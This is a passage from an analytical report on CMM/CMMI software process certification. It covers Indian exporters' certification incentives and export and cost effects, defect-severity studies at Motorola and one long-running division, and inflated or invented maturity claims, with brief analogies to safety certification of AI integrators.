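Farmers required its suppliers to be at Level 5 but made little use of their processes. Alan Stanley, a program manager there, told Computerworld that the rule was a way to separate the best companies from the rest. Farmers otherwise told its suppliers how to do the work, and he didn't think it had really benefited from their being at Level 5. The consultant Bart Perkins described a similar mismatch, in which a Level 5 supplier expects detailed requirements with measurements attached, while a Level 1 client might have its requirements on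 the back of an envelope. Such a client can demand the certificate but cannot tell whether the supplier works as the certificate implies.

Companies also felt pressure from rivals. Jalote reports that once some companies had reached high levels, others felt they had to follow to "not be left behind", and that marketing departments pushed for higher ratings because customers noticed them. Gao and Gopal's study lets us compare this pressure with other motives.

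### Which firms reached Level 3

Gao and Gopal began with the 200 largest Indian information technology firms by sales in 2000. They removed hardware vendors, consultancies and infrastructure providers, then kept the 66 firms they could match to NASSCOM's directories. These 66 accounted for about 65 per cent of the industry's exports. With an average of 1,450 employees, they were much larger than Arora and Asundi's firms. About two thirds obtained a CMM certificate between 1997 and 2002.

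The first part of the study estimates how likely a firm was to reach Level 3 in a given year if it had not already done so. Low-cost firms and exporters were more likely to certify, which is the selection effect described earlier. In the full sample, a firm with ISO 9001 had roughly six times the odds of reaching Level 3 as a firm without it, which supports Jalote's view that ISO gave firms a head start. In the smaller sample with cost data, the ISO effect was not statistically reliable.

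The certification of competitors had the largest reported effect. For each firm, Gao and Gopal calculated the share of direct competitors (firms serving the same industries, such as retail or transport) that held Level 3 or higher. An increase of one standard deviation in this share, or about 21 percentage points, raised a firm's propensity to certify by 27.6 per cent, compared with 14.8 per cent for an increase of one standard deviation in exports. Both figures are almost certainly percentage points, because the coefficient underlying the 27.6 figure implies that the odds of certifying rose about seventeenfold. For a firm with a low initial chance of certifying, that is far more than a proportional increase of 27.6 per cent.

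The direction of this effect is more trustworthy than its size. Across six versions of the analysis, the coefficient on competitors' certification is always positive and statistically significant, but it ranges from about 10 to 43. Certification was rising almost everywhere in these years, so rivals' influence is hard to separate from the general trend, even though Gao and Gopal control for the year.

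The result also does not prove that firms were copying each other. If several American retailers started to require Level 3 from their suppliers, all the Indian firms that serve retailers would certify at about the same time. They would seem to be responding to each other when they were responding to the same customers. Jalote's account suggests that firms did both.

### Exports after certification

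The second part of the study covers what changed in the year after a firm reached Level 3. Exports rose under every method, but the estimated increases differed widely. The percentages in the table are based on the assumption that Gao and Gopal measured exports in logarithms.

| Comparison | Firms | Coefficient (standard error) | Implied rise in exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified with uncertified firms | 42 | 0.652 (0.165) | 92% |
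| Each firm with itself over time | 42 | 0.235 (0.128) | 26% |
| Each firm with itself, larger sample without cost data | 65 | 0.368 (0.169) | 44% |
| Firms in 2000, corrected for self-selection | 57 | 1.526 (0.521) | 360% |

Gao and Gopal say that their most conservative estimate, 0.235, means about 1.25 million rupees of extra revenue. This must be a mistake. The average firm in the sample exported 1,854 million rupees' worth of services a year, so the gain would be less than a tenth of 1 per cent, hardly worth an appraisal. The size of the coefficients strongly suggests that exports are in logarithms. If so, the multiplier is *e* to the power of 0.235, or about 1.26, and exports would be 26 per cent higher, which is about 490 million rupees for the average firm. The 1.25 million figure seems to come from misreading the multiplier as millions of rupees.

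The estimate is also imprecise, being significant only at the 10 per cent level, with a 95 per cent confidence interval that runs from a fall of 2 per cent to a rise of 63 per cent. Comparing each firm with itself over time removes the effect of constant advantages, such as a good founder, but not of temporary ones. A firm that has just won a big foreign client may seek Level 3 because of that client, and its exports would have risen anyway.

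The correction for self-selection was supposed to deal with this problem, but it produces the least believable estimate in the table, that a certified firm would export 4.6 times as much as a similar uncertified one. Arora and Asundi's correction also made their estimate implausibly large. The estimate here is probably too large because the correction uses firms' characteristics in 1999, including their exports, to predict which ones were certified. The method requires some characteristics that affect exports in 2000 only through certification, but a firm's exports in 1999 also affect its exports in 2000 through the clients it already has.

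The sample may also be biased in favour of certification. Gao and Gopal chose firms by their sales in 2000, halfway through the period, so a firm that reached Level 3 in 1998 and then lost its customers would probably not appear.

Arora and Asundi found that firms certified to ISO 9001 grew by adding staff and earned no more at a given size. Gao and Gopal also controlled for the number of employees, but found higher exports. Firms might have charged foreign clients more, kept a larger share of their staff busy on paid work, or moved people from domestic projects to export ones. Moving people can't explain much at the average firm, where exports already made up 87 per cent of revenue. Higher prices would fit with clients valuing Level 3 more than ISO 9001, but Gao and Gopal had no data on prices or quality to check this.

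### A jump in the first year

Gao and Gopal also estimated the gain year by year. In the first year after certification, export growth was about 34 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been, though again this is significant only at the 10 per cent level. In the second year, the estimated extra growth was about 5 per cent and indistinguishable from zero, and they found no reliable effect in later years.

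They describe this as a short-term effect, which could give the wrong impression. If a firm's exports jump from 100 million rupees to 134 million and then grow at the same rate as everyone else's, the firm has kept its gain. The certificate raised its exports once without permanently raising their growth rate.

Gao and Gopal take the pattern as support for signalling, since buyers learn about the certificate once and respond once. If the CMM had led to the continuous improvement its designers promised, one might expect the gains to keep growing. That is reasonable, but a single lasting improvement in how a firm works would also produce a single jump. Gao and Gopal also acknowledge that testing properly for continued improvement would require data from a longer period than 1997 to 2002.

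### Whether costs fell

The study measures average cost as operating costs divided by sales. The typical firm spent about 85 rupees for every 100 rupees of sales. After it reached Level 3, that figure fell by 7.3 rupees when each firm was compared with itself and by 4.3 rupees under a second method. Gao and Gopal call the reduction small. But a fall from 85 rupees to about 78 would raise the operating surplus from 15 rupees to about 22, an increase of almost half.

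The fall could also have happened without more efficient work. If a certified firm raises its prices, its costs fall as a share of sales even if its engineers work as before. A firm also spends heavily on consultants, training and documents before its appraisal, and some of that spending stops afterwards, so its costs would drop from an unusually high starting point.

When Gao and Gopal corrected for self-selection, the estimated reduction became a rise of 8.4 rupees, with a standard error of 12.1. But only 38 firms had the necessary data for 2000, and the margin of error includes both a large fall in costs and a much larger rise, so the test does not rule out a saving.

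The summary of Gao and Gopal's 2007 conference paper reports better cost efficiency after certification, but the paper's conclusion reports no significant evidence of an effect on costs. The 2009 journal version, *Certification in the Indian Offshore IT Services Industry*, reports significant gains in exports but not in cost structure. Gao and Gopal favour signalling as the explanation over two alternatives, that firms sought certification to become more efficient and that they sought it because those around them expected it.

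### Which firms gained most

Gao, Gopal and Agarwal (2010), in *Contingent Effects of Quality Signaling*, found that a certificate raised exports more for firms that offered diverse services, for firms outside clusters of software companies, and for firms with few certified competitors.

The first two results make sense if buyers knew less about these firms. A client can ask other banks about a specialist in banking software, but they can tell it less about a supplier that also works for airlines and hospitals. A firm far from a hub such as Bangalore may also get fewer visitors and benefit less from its location's reputation. Banerjee and Duflo's contracts fit this explanation, since ISO 9001 mattered most for young firms without a track record.

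The third result is consistent with the earlier study if late certifiers were mainly trying to avoid losses. That would explain why firms were more likely to certify when more of their rivals had done so, even though they gained less from it. If only two suppliers out of ten have Level 5, a buyer has little reason to distrust the rest. Once eight have it, the remaining two look suspicious, and a company with a rule like the one at Farmers will not consider them at all. One of these two may then pay for an appraisal to keep its existing clients. Its exports hardly grow, but they might have shrunk without the certificate.

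Once a few firms and large buyers had made the certificate important, competition could keep pushing other firms to get it, even as each new holder gained less from it. A safety certificate could spread among AI integrators in the same way. The last firms to join would have the weakest commercial reason to do more than the appraisal required.

### The certificate and the practice

The data on Indian exporters show much more about how the certificate spread than about how the practice did. Gao and Gopal's variables cover whether a firm held Level 3, what it exported and what it spent, but not how often colleagues reviewed one another's code or whether a project manager could skip a test to meet a deadline. The adoption figures would look the same if half the late certifiers had copied their rivals' methods and the other half had copied only their paperwork.

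The 2001 survey gives a closer view of daily work, though it relies on organisations' own descriptions. Of the Level 4 and 5 organisations that replied, 95 per cent used control charts, which separate unusual results from ordinary variation, and 95 per cent had an independent quality assurance group. Only 31 per cent used formal hypothesis tests. Paulk and colleagues also found a few respondents who did not know what an inspection or a walkthrough was. Respondents at Level 4 or 5 should have known, because both are standard forms of peer review, which the CMM requires from Level 3. The survey combined Indian and American organisations, so these respondents may not have been in India.

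Jalote wrote that many firms wanted a rating to prove themselves to customers, but that most were "smart enough" to use the models to improve their work too. *Its Quality that Has Done the Trick* repeats this judgement and contrasts India with China, where probably none of the about 1,000 software companies in the Beijing area had reached Level 4 or 5. Jalote had run one of the Indian programmes, so his opinion is well informed but may be biased.

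The quality consultant Tom Gilb thought Indian companies focused too much on the CMM and too little on stating their projects' goals in numbers. Mohnot replied in Dataquest that software exports were growing by 32 per cent a year, largely because of the industry's attention to quality. However, Mohnot's own firm sold advice on quality, and exports would also have grown if customers had trusted the certificates, even if the software had not improved.

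The reception of a later standard suggests that client recognition mattered a great deal. DQWeek reported that by 2003 certification had become a "foregone conclusion" among Indian companies that ran call centres and back offices for foreign clients. Carnegie Mellon University, the home of the CMM, had developed eSCM, a new model for this kind of outsourcing. Its supporters argued that it covered problems older standards missed, such as how to hand work back when a contract ends. Quality managers were open to it but lukewarm. Their companies already had ISO certificates or a call-centre standard called COPC, and clients accepted those.

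Sometimes good practice passed directly from supplier to client. Helen Cousins, a former chief information officer of the American company Cendant, told Computerworld that working with a Level 5 supplier had forced her staff to define more clearly what they wanted. She had also noticed that discipline "starts rubbing off" when people work side by side.

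## Whether software had fewer serious defects at higher maturity levels

Finding out whether a firm's software improved requires defect records from before and after it moved up the maturity levels, which Indian exporters' sales figures cannot replace. Few firms keep such records for long or let researchers see them. The most detailed set comes from a division of a large information technology company that spent 20 years building one system for one customer. *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?* (Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter, 2012) analyses the system's defects as the division moved from Level 1 to Level 5 of the CMM.

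The system managed inventory and had 7.7 million lines of code. The division built it in a series of projects that averaged 9.6 months each. Harter and colleagues had records of 7,545 defects. The division and its customer found 6,190 of these in testing, before the customer accepted the software (development defects), and users found the other 1,355 afterwards (production defects).

The division rose slowly from Level 1 to Level 3 over the first 12 years, fell to Level 2 in year 13 and returned to Level 3 in year 14. Appraisers rated it at Level 5 in the final years.

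### Why a single firm makes a good test

Comparisons between firms are subject to the selection effect. Harter and colleagues compared the division with itself over time, so differences between firms can't explain their results. The customer, programming language, hiring policies and management structure stayed the same for 20 years.

The measurements had more checks than usual. Teams from outside the division did every appraisal. Before each project began, the division and the customer separately rated how complex it was and how clear its requirements were, then met to settle any differences. This meant nobody could call a project complex only after it had gone badly. The two sides also checked each other's defect reports and followed a written procedure for rating severity.

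The year-long fall to Level 2 also helps test whether the software improved only because engineers were getting to know the system. If so, the fall should have made no difference. Harter and colleagues report that severe defects made up a larger share of the total when the level was lower, but they did not analyse the fall separately. Something else, such as the loss of good managers, could have lowered both the level and the quality of the work.

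Other changes over 20 years are harder to rule out. The statistical model does not include calendar time, so if better testing tools arrived as the maturity level rose, the estimated effect of the CMM would include their benefit. Harter and colleagues did check team experience, staff turnover, team size and the number of software releases, and none had a significant effect.

### The share of defects that were severe

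In this study, a severe defect is one that crashes the system or makes part of it fail, for example by losing data or calculating a wrong figure. Other defects are minor faults or cosmetic errors. Severe defects made up 58 per cent of those found in development and 61 per cent of those found in production. The ratings reflect disruption to the customer's business, which is related to harm but not the same as it.

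The study measures the share of defects that were severe, which can fall even as the number of severe defects rises. Suppose testers find 100 defects in one release, 60 of them severe, and 200 in the next, 90 of them severe. The share drops from 60 to 45 per cent, although the number of severe defects has risen by half. The share would also drop if testers got better at noticing trivial defects. Interpreting the results therefore requires evidence on total defects, which comes later in this section.

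Better processes might raise the share of defects that are severe, because reviewers could catch easy coding mistakes and miss deeper ones. Something like this happened at Hewlett-Packard. Harter and colleagues recount that after nine years of an improvement programme, the company had cut defects per line of released software sixfold but critical and serious defects only 2.5-fold.

They expected the CMM to do better because the software researcher Capers Jones had traced the worst defects mainly to requirements and the next worst to design. A firm that follows the CMM reviews both before it writes much code. This reasoning applies less to many Indian exporters, since their clients usually worked out the requirements and overall design.

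### Complex projects gained and simple ones hardly did

The table gives the model's predictions for the share of defects that were severe. "Complex" and "simple" projects are half a standard deviation above and below average complexity, respectively.

| Kind of project | Development defects, Level 1 | Development defects, Level 5 | Production defects, Level 1 | Production defects, Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
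| Average | 63.61% | 52.83% | 79.99% | 26.20% |
| Simple | 61.33% | 60.19% | 76.69% | 36.87% |
| Complex | 65.84% | 45.38% | 82.99% | 17.39% |
| Small | 58.10% | 61.27% | 78.69% | 33.23% |
| Large | 68.85% | 44.26% | 81.24% | 20.03% |
| Clear requirements | 64.00% | 46.62% | 77.84% | 23.63% |
| Ambiguous requirements | 63.21% | 58.98% | 82.01% | 28.92% |

During development, the share of defects that are severe is lower at higher maturity levels by about 20 percentage points for complex projects and 25 for large ones. It barely changes for simple projects and rises slightly for small ones. This is plausible, because a few engineers can keep a small design in their heads, while a large project needs formal reviews and version control to stop one team's change from breaking another team's work.

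The drop in serious defects is much larger for those found in production, and even simple and small projects have fewer of these. Production defects also matter most to users, since they got past every test. Harter and colleagues suggest that the benefit builds up, because a mistake that engineers avoid in design cannot cause problems later.

The percentages come from a formula fitted to all the defects at once. For production defects on an average project, it is approximately

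P(severe) = Φ(0.84 − 0.37 × (level − 1)),

where Φ converts a score into a probability using the normal distribution. At Level 1 the score is 0.84, which gives 80 per cent. At Level 5 it is −0.64, which gives 26 per cent. For development defects the starting score is 0.35 and each level subtracts only 0.07.

The formula subtracts the same amount for each level, so it cannot show whether reaching Level 3 helped more than reaching Level 5. The predictions for Level 5 are also based on a minority of the data. At least half of the development defects came from projects at Level 2 or below.

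The evidence on development defects is weaker than it looks in the table. In the raw data, the correlation between maturity level and severity is −0.009, or almost zero. The effect appears only after Harter and colleagues adjust for each project's size, complexity and ambiguity. They had good reason to adjust, since the division took on more complex projects as it matured, which could have hidden an improvement. But this shift also means that the division probably built few complex projects at Level 1 and few simple ones at Level 5, and the contrast between complex and simple projects depends heavily on those cases. The average effect has a *p*-value of 0.03 on a one-sided test, or about 0.06 on the more usual two-sided test.

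The production result is more robust. The raw correlation is −0.15, and the estimated effect is large and highly significant whether or not the analysis adjusts for the type of project.

Both results may be less precise than the count of 7,545 defects suggests. Defects in the same project share its size and complexity, and largely its maturity level, so they are not independent evidence about the CMM. Harter and colleagues do not say whether they adjusted for this, and the averages they report imply roughly 70 software products in all. The division also had a reason to argue for lower severity ratings, because the contract required it to fix severe production defects quickly but let it postpone minor ones. The customer and users reviewed each rating, so any resulting bias is probably small.

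### When the requirements are unclear

Harter and colleagues scored the ambiguity of each project's requirements from 1 (the developers are the users) to 5 (the requirements are ambiguous, incomplete and changing rapidly). Moving from maturity Level 1 to Level 5 cut the share of development defects that were severe by 17 percentage points when requirements were fairly clear, but by only 4 points when they were fairly ambiguous.

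This is probably because a disciplined process mostly checks software against its specification. An insurer might want the invented claims firm's agent to refuse any car repair claim that has no invoice. The team can put such claims in its test file and count the agent's mistakes. But if the insurer wants the agent to refer "suspicious" claims to a person, two experienced adjusters may disagree about which claims those are. The firm could follow its re-testing procedure perfectly and still release an agent that lets obvious fraud through, because nobody wrote down what counts as suspicious.

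Harter and colleagues conclude that firms should spend money on clarifying requirements as well as on process, since each makes the other more useful. Safety certifiers could apply this by requiring AI integrators to state which harms they are trying to prevent, and how they would recognise them, before grading how well they test.

The severe share of production defects fell by about 54 points for clear projects and 53 for ambiguous ones, which is not a significant difference. Harter and colleagues suggest that the benefits carried forward from earlier stages outweighed the effect of ambiguity. Acceptance testing may also have settled many of the open questions by then, since the customer could see what the software did and object. A mature process can therefore help even when a project starts out vague, at least if the customer tests the software thoroughly before using it.

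### Total defects, time and effort

The evidence on total defects is similar. *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort* (Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter, 2000) found that higher maturity was associated with higher quality across 30 software products from one firm. A later paper by Agrawal and Chari gives the size of the effect as a 1.589 per cent rise in quality for each 1 per cent rise in maturity.

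The estimate suggests a large improvement in quality, which here means roughly the number of lines of code per defect. The formula implies that going from Level 1 to Level 3 multiplies quality by 3 to the power of 1.589, or about 5.7, so the same amount of code would contain less than a fifth as many defects. These figures should not be taken literally, because level numbers are only ranks and a Level 3 organisation is not three times as mature as one at Level 1.

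The 2000 study found that better processes took extra effort, but the firm saved more by having fewer defects to fix, so its projects took less time and work overall. *The Life Cycle Effects of Software Process Improvement* (Harter, Slaughter and Krishnan, 1998) estimated that each 1 per cent rise in quality cut development time by 0.45 per cent and effort by 0.61 per cent. The savings were larger in supporting work such as management and quality assurance, partly because senior managers had to get involved when errors occurred.

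The 1998 analysis also found that each further improvement in process raised quality by less than the one before. If safety practice follows the same pattern, getting many careless integrators to a modest maturity level could prevent more harm than getting a few careful ones to the highest level.

In *Process Maturity and Software Quality*, Harter and Slaughter (2000) followed about 33 products through development, the customer's acceptance tests and live use. Higher maturity was associated with better quality at each stage, although the direct link was weakest in live use. Products that were good at one stage tended to be good at the next, so Harter and Slaughter argued that a firm has to design quality in and cannot add it by testing at the end.

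These studies probably cover fewer than four separate cases. The 1998 analysis describes a systems integration division that built a material planning system between 1984 and 1996. The 2012 study describes a systems integration division that built an inventory system over 20 years and reached Level 3 after 12 years. The descriptions are so similar that the later study probably continues the earlier work at the same division.

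### Motorola's figures

Motorola reported a similar improvement. *How Software Process Improvement Helped Motorola* (Diaz and Sligo, 1997) gives figures from 34 projects at the company's Government Electronics Division, which had about 350 software engineers. Diaz and Sligo converted the code into equivalent lines of assembly language so they could compare projects written in different programming languages.

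| Level | Defects per million equivalent lines | Projects | Productivity, relative to Level 2 | Speed, relative to an earlier project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not given | 3 | not given | 1.0 |
| 2 | 890 | 9 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 411 | 5 | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 205 | 8 | 2.3 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 126 | 9 | 2.8 | 7.8 |

Each level roughly halved the number of defects, though the last step reduced it by somewhat less. Diaz and Sligo counted a problem as a defect only if it escaped the phase of work in which someone introduced it. A design mistake that a colleague spotted during the design phase did not count. They credit much of the gain at Level 3 to peer review, which catches problems within the phase in this way.

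Speed and productivity fell at Level 3, and Diaz and Sligo blamed the number of new procedures staff had to learn at once. They called Level 3 the least beneficial level to aim for. Yet by 2004, according to Koch, many US government agencies required bidders to have reached it. A buyer with this rule might get software with half the defects, but from a supplier whose work had become slower and more expensive, at least for a while.

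Motorola's figures are less reliable than those of Harter and colleagues because each project assessed its own level every quarter. Nine projects placed themselves at Level 5, although an outside assessment in November 1995 had put the division at Level 4. That assessment rated the division's policies at Level 5 but did not verify that projects followed them. Motorola was also running separate programmes to improve quality and speed, and Diaz and Sligo, who worked there, say the improvements were not all due to the CMM.

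Many projects were also unfinished. Diaz and Sligo adjusted for this by counting only the completed share of each project's code, but a project that has not reached its final tests may still contain undiscovered defects. The division was trying to start all new projects at Level 5 because it found existing ones very hard to change. If the Level 5 projects were newer and had been through less testing, the figure of 126 is too low.

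Combining the two companies' figures gives a rough estimate of how severe defects change with maturity level. At Motorola, total defects fell sevenfold between Levels 2 and 5, from 890 to 126 per million lines. In the 2012 model, the severe share of development defects on an average project falls from 61 to 53 per cent over the same levels. If both applied to one firm, severe defects would fall roughly eightfold, from about 543 to 67 per million lines. The drop in total defects accounts for almost all of this reduction.

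### A comparison of 89 applications

A comparison across many companies was much less favourable. Reasoning, a company that inspected software automatically, examined 89 applications. Koch reports that it found no average difference in the number of code defects between companies that said they had a CMM level and those that did not. Companies that said they were at Level 5 had more defects on average than anyone else.

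The companies declared their own levels, and some suppliers claimed levels they did not have. If this was common among the 89, the Level 5 group included firms that only claimed to follow the model. Koch doesn't say how many companies were at each level or whether the applications were similar in size and difficulty, so Level 5 companies may have been writing harder software.

Reasoning also looked only for defects in code, and an automated inspection cannot detect whether the designers misunderstood what the customer wanted. If Jones was right that the worst defects come from requirements and design, companies at high maturity levels could have had fewer severe failures even with as many coding errors as companies at lower levels.

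Even so, a declared level did not predict cleaner code in Reasoning's sample, so a buyer who checked nothing else could not have used it to choose a supplier with cleaner code. Buyers of offshore software often had only the supplier's word. The division that Harter and colleagues studied, by contrast, had a customer whose auditors examined its processes and its defects for 20 years.

Reasoning then sent the code back to the developers for repair and inspected it again. Only the code from companies with CMM levels had improved. A company used to tracking defects would be better at fixing those reported to it. This ability matters for safety because an integrator cannot foresee every way its agent will fail and must be able to fix failures once someone reports them. But the repair test does not show that the CMM gave companies this ability, because they may have been more diligent before they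 adopted it.

### Quality inside Indian firms

No published study appears to compare defects at certified and uncertified Indian software firms. Arora and Asundi wrote in 1999 that there was "very little systematic evidence" on how ISO certification related to firms' performance, and later studies of Indian exporters mainly covered sales and costs. Issac, Rajendran and Anantharaman (2004) examined this relationship more directly in a survey and reported that quality certifications affected operational performance at Indian software firms. Their summary does not mention defects or explain how they compared firms.

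Two other studies examined projects at Level 5 firms. Agrawal and Chari (2007), in *Software Effort, Quality, and Cycle Time*, collected data on 37 projects at four outsourcing companies. They tested whether the number of defects that customers found in the first three months of use depended on the software's size and complexity, the team's skill, pressure to finish early, changes in requirements and several other factors. Only size made a significant difference. By their formula, a system of 100,000 lines would have about 16 such defects and one of 200,000 lines about 19.

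Agrawal and Chari concluded that highly mature processes weaken the influence of every factor except size. If so, a buyer would depend less on which team it got. But they had no projects from lower levels to compare, and only 31 of the 37 projects had defect data, so they could easily have missed a real effect of complexity or skill. Their formula's defect predictions were also off by about 49 per cent on average, so something other than size clearly affected the number of defects.

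Their projects also had unusually clear requirements, with an average of only seven changes after the customer agreed to them. Agrawal and Chari's contacts at the companies said this was partly because the suppliers helped clients write better requirements. That may be one way experienced suppliers avoid the problem that Harter and colleagues found with ambiguous projects.

*Work Dispersion, Process-Based Learning and Offshore Software Development Performance* (Ramasubbu, Mithas and colleagues, 2008) examines 42 projects at a Level 5 company with more than 19,000 employees. Each project divided its work between a centre in India and one in the United States. An independent agency had picked the projects at random for an audit, so the company could not offer only its best projects.

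All 42 projects shared one certificate, but the effort they put into the CMM's processes varied widely. Project managers could adapt the standard process, with formal approval, and decided how much time to spend on each part of it. The company could not bill clients for this time. Ramasubbu and colleagues measured quality by the number of problems customers reported during acceptance tests and the warranty period, relative to the software's size. They found that more effort on process offset some of the harm from splitting work between distant sites.

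The benefit came through what Ramasubbu and colleagues call learning activities, in which staff analyse what happened on a project and why, and develop the skills to deal with it. At the claims firm, two teams might both log every wrongful refusal. One just files the log, while the other meets each month to find out why the agent refused those claims and changes its tests accordingly. Both teams could satisfy an appraiser who asks to see the log, but only the second would be likely to make fewer mistakes the following month.

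## False and inflated Level 5 claims

In a 2004 investigation for *CIO*, a magazine for chief information officers, the journalist Christopher Koch found that software companies routinely exaggerated their CMM levels and that some made them up. His evidence came from interviews, some of them anonymous, and a search of a news database. It shows how firms could mislead buyers, but not how many did.

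### A few projects, a whole company

Every services company that Koch interviewed claimed that its level applied to the whole company, although appraisers had examined only 10 to 30 per cent of its projects. A Software Engineering Institute official denied that anyone made such claims. But a quick search turned up four companies (Cognizant, Patni, Satyam and Zensar) advertising "enterprise CMM 5" without explaining where the appraisals took place or how many projects they covered.

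The companies' argument was that all their projects shared one standard process, as Level 3 requires, so if some followed it well, the others should too. A random sample can support this reasoning if it is large enough. Suppose a company has 300 projects and 60 of them ignore the process. If appraisers pick 30 projects at random, the chance that they miss all 60 is about one in a thousand. If they pick only three, the chance is about one in two. If the company picks the projects, it can leave out all 60 that ignore the process.

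A lead appraiser's blog post, *CMMI V2.0 Random Sample Generation* (2021), describes an appraisal that rated a unit of 50,000 people after looking at one four-person project. The appraisal also skipped planning, requirements and measurement.

American contractors also used ratings that covered only part of the company. In Route Fifty's *Feds must weigh worth of vendors' CMM claims*, the former Air Force official Lloyd Mosemann said in 2002 that virtually every large defence contractor had at least one organisation at Level 4 or above, but that less mature organisations still wrote most defence software. He blamed programme managers for not insisting on a level for the part of the company that would do the work.

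### Levels that never expired

Once a company had a level, it could claim it forever. The institute called an appraisal a "snapshot in time", and most experts thought that after two years a company was probably no longer at the same level. Koch reports that some Indian companies were adding as many as 50 to 60 developers a week. At 50 a week, a company would add about 5,200 developers in the two years after its appraisal. It may also have bought other companies or rewritten its process in that time.

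An appraisal that is old or covered only part of a firm can lead to decoupling, even if no one lies about the original appraisal. At the invented claims firm, appraisers might examine the team that handles home and car claims but not the travel team. A year later, the engineers who ran the re-testing might have left, but the firm's website would still advertise Level 3.

### Coached staff, bought ratings and invented ones

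David Constant, a lead appraiser, told Koch about a company whose managers had coached all the developers on what to say in their confidential interviews. Constant stopped the interviews and started choosing people himself, naming each one just before the interview. He thought the company was good enough to reach its level without the coaching.

A company could also have one of its own employees lead the appraisal. The other team members were employees either way, and one lead appraiser said that they had to be objective while their employer wanted a particular level.

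Some companies tried to buy a rating. In about 1994 an executive asked two appraisers, "How much for a Level 2?" One walked out, but the other stayed and the company got its rating. Another appraiser told Koch that some Chinese consultancies promised their clients a level and then expected him to award it. The institute would acknowledge only one recent case of revoking an appraiser's licence, over an improper Level 4 rating.

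The easiest method was to invent a level. In 2003 an offshore supplier told a Chicago company that it was at Level 4, although nobody had ever appraised the supplier. Reaching a high level honestly took years, and a small firm might consider a false claim less risky than turning away work in the meantime.

Firms could also hold a rating they had not earned without intending to deceive anyone. Presson (2004), in *Shawn Presson's Response to Christopher Koch's Article in CIO*, recalls meeting a man from an offshore organisation with a Level 4 rating and more than 300 projects. Each project had written its own rules for adapting the standard process, in a document as thick as a big-city phone book. This variation meant the organisation could not measure its process across projects, as Level 4 requires, and Presson doubted that it had even reached Level 3. Its managers did not understand what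 they were doing and someone had told them they had succeeded, so they weren't necessarily dishonest.

### Why buyers did not check

Buyers had made Level 5 a condition of bidding, which gave suppliers a strong reason to claim it, but few buyers asked for evidence. V. Srinivisan, chief executive of ICICI Infotech, an Indian company that claimed Level 5, told Koch that "not even 10 percent" of customers wanted proof.

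Customers who did ask might not have learned much. The lead appraiser wrote a report for each company that listed its weaknesses, but the company decided whether customers could see it. These reports had no standard format, and one appraiser complained that companies made her condense her findings into slides that glossed over important details.

The institute did not help buyers check these claims either. Its published list had 86 organisations claiming Level 5 by 2002, according to Route Fifty, but it did not vouch for them and kept appraisers' results confidential. Its spokesman said that, as a federally funded research centre, it had to avoid any statement that might seem to certify a company's results. "We weren't chartered to be policemen," its quality manager, Will Hayes, told Koch. The institute also would not identify appraisers it had disciplined.

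Some buyers discovered the problem only after work had started. Rick Harris managed application development at OnStar, General Motors' in-car communications division. His staff had to teach a manager at a Level 5 supplier how to write a test plan. On another project, they found out for themselves that the supplier was far behind schedule.

### The case for the model

Watts Humphrey did not deny the cheating, and expected it wherever a simple number was worth a lot of money. But he didn't want the institute to become a regulator, because that "wouldn't excuse anyone from doing their homework". The experts Koch consulted did not question the model, and thought companies that truly adopted it would serve their customers better. Koch had only anecdotes for this, but the later study of one division's defects over 20 years also supports it.

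Presson blamed buyers for demanding a rating they did not understand. He advised them to ask for data on a supplier's performance, to learn enough about the maturity model to notice absurd claims, and to find out who had paid the appraiser.

This is a good defence of the model but a weaker one of the certificate. A certificate helps buyers mainly by saving them some of the checking, and it saves little if every buyer has to investigate the sample, the date, the appraiser and the supplier's results. A large insurer can afford that investigation, but a small company hiring its first offshore supplier probably can't.

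The quality consultant Tom Gilb argued that high levels had become a commodity in India. He told Dataquest that adopting the model had been the right strategy when it set Indian companies apart from Western ones, but that now most Indian companies boasted of a level, they should compete on the business results they achieved for customers. "Most" exaggerated the share across the whole industry, though not among the large firms that Gao and Gopal studied. False claims make a level lose its value as a signal sooner, because they let firms advertise it without doing the work.

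### Repairs under CMMI

The US Defense Department eventually noticed the same gap between suppliers' appraised levels and how they worked. *Improving the Integrity of the CMMI Product Suite* (Schaeffer, Osiecki and colleagues, 2007) reports that some suppliers worked below their appraised levels, and that some did not use the appraised processes on new projects or were slow to adopt them. A diagram in *Understanding and Leveraging a Supplier's CMMI Efforts* (Osiecki, 2006) shows a company whose published level comes from one division while the buyer's project is in another. Osiecki blamed "level-mania" in marketing.

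CMMI's sponsors tightened the rules in a new version that was compulsory for all appraisals after August 2007. The table draws on Schaeffer and colleagues and on Hayes (2006), *Strengthening the Credibility of Maturity Level 4&5 Appraisals*.

| Weakness | New rule | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| A few projects stood for a whole company | A disclosure statement names the unit and projects, and gives the share sampled | Appraisers could still choose favourable projects |
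| Levels lasted for life | Results expire after three years | Staff and products can change sooner |
| Employees led appraisals of their own company | The lead appraiser comes from outside | Employees can still join the team |
| Appraisers awarded levels too easily | The institute reviews each appraisal before the company can announce it | The review relies mainly on paperwork |
| Companies could produce documents for the visit | Documents must predate the appraisal | Managers can still coach interviewees |
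| Companies invented levels | Defence contractors must post their results on a public register | Other companies can stay off it |

A current certificate is much more specific than "enterprise CMM 5". One from Siemens (2024) gives Level 3 to a single unit in India, Advanta Global Delivery India - Solution Engineering, and expires on 30 April 2027.

The institute also began to certify the appraisers who could award Levels 4 and 5. Of the first 84 applications it reviewed, 66 passed and 18 failed, but nine of the 18 passed on appeal. The institute therefore rejected only about one applicant in nine at this first stage, though the rest still faced an oral examination.

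### Whether the repairs worked

Wilson (2009), in *Publicly Reported Data Begging for Analysis*, found that Level 5's share of valid appraisals on the public register fell from 29 per cent in July 2005 to under 5.6 per cent in November 2009. In India, the combined share at Levels 4 and 5 fell from 36.5 to 20.1 per cent. At first sight, these falls suggest that the new rules removed many weak ratings.

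The number of high ratings did not fall, however. India had 57 published appraisals in 2005 and 280 in 2009, so the number at Levels 4 and 5 rose from about 21 to about 56. Worldwide, there were slightly more Level 5 ratings than in 2005. The shares fell largely because many more organisations reached Level 3, especially in China, where the government offered a stipend for doing so.

The rules may still have discouraged some firms from seeking Level 5. Wilson, an engineering director at the defence contractor Northrop Grumman, thought some firms stayed at Level 3 because the institute had begun auditing higher ratings in 2008 without clear criteria. That would deter honest firms as well as weak ones. The drop also looks smaller when measured from a profile of 878 organisations by Carnegie Mellon University (2005), in which about 22 per cent were at Level 5.

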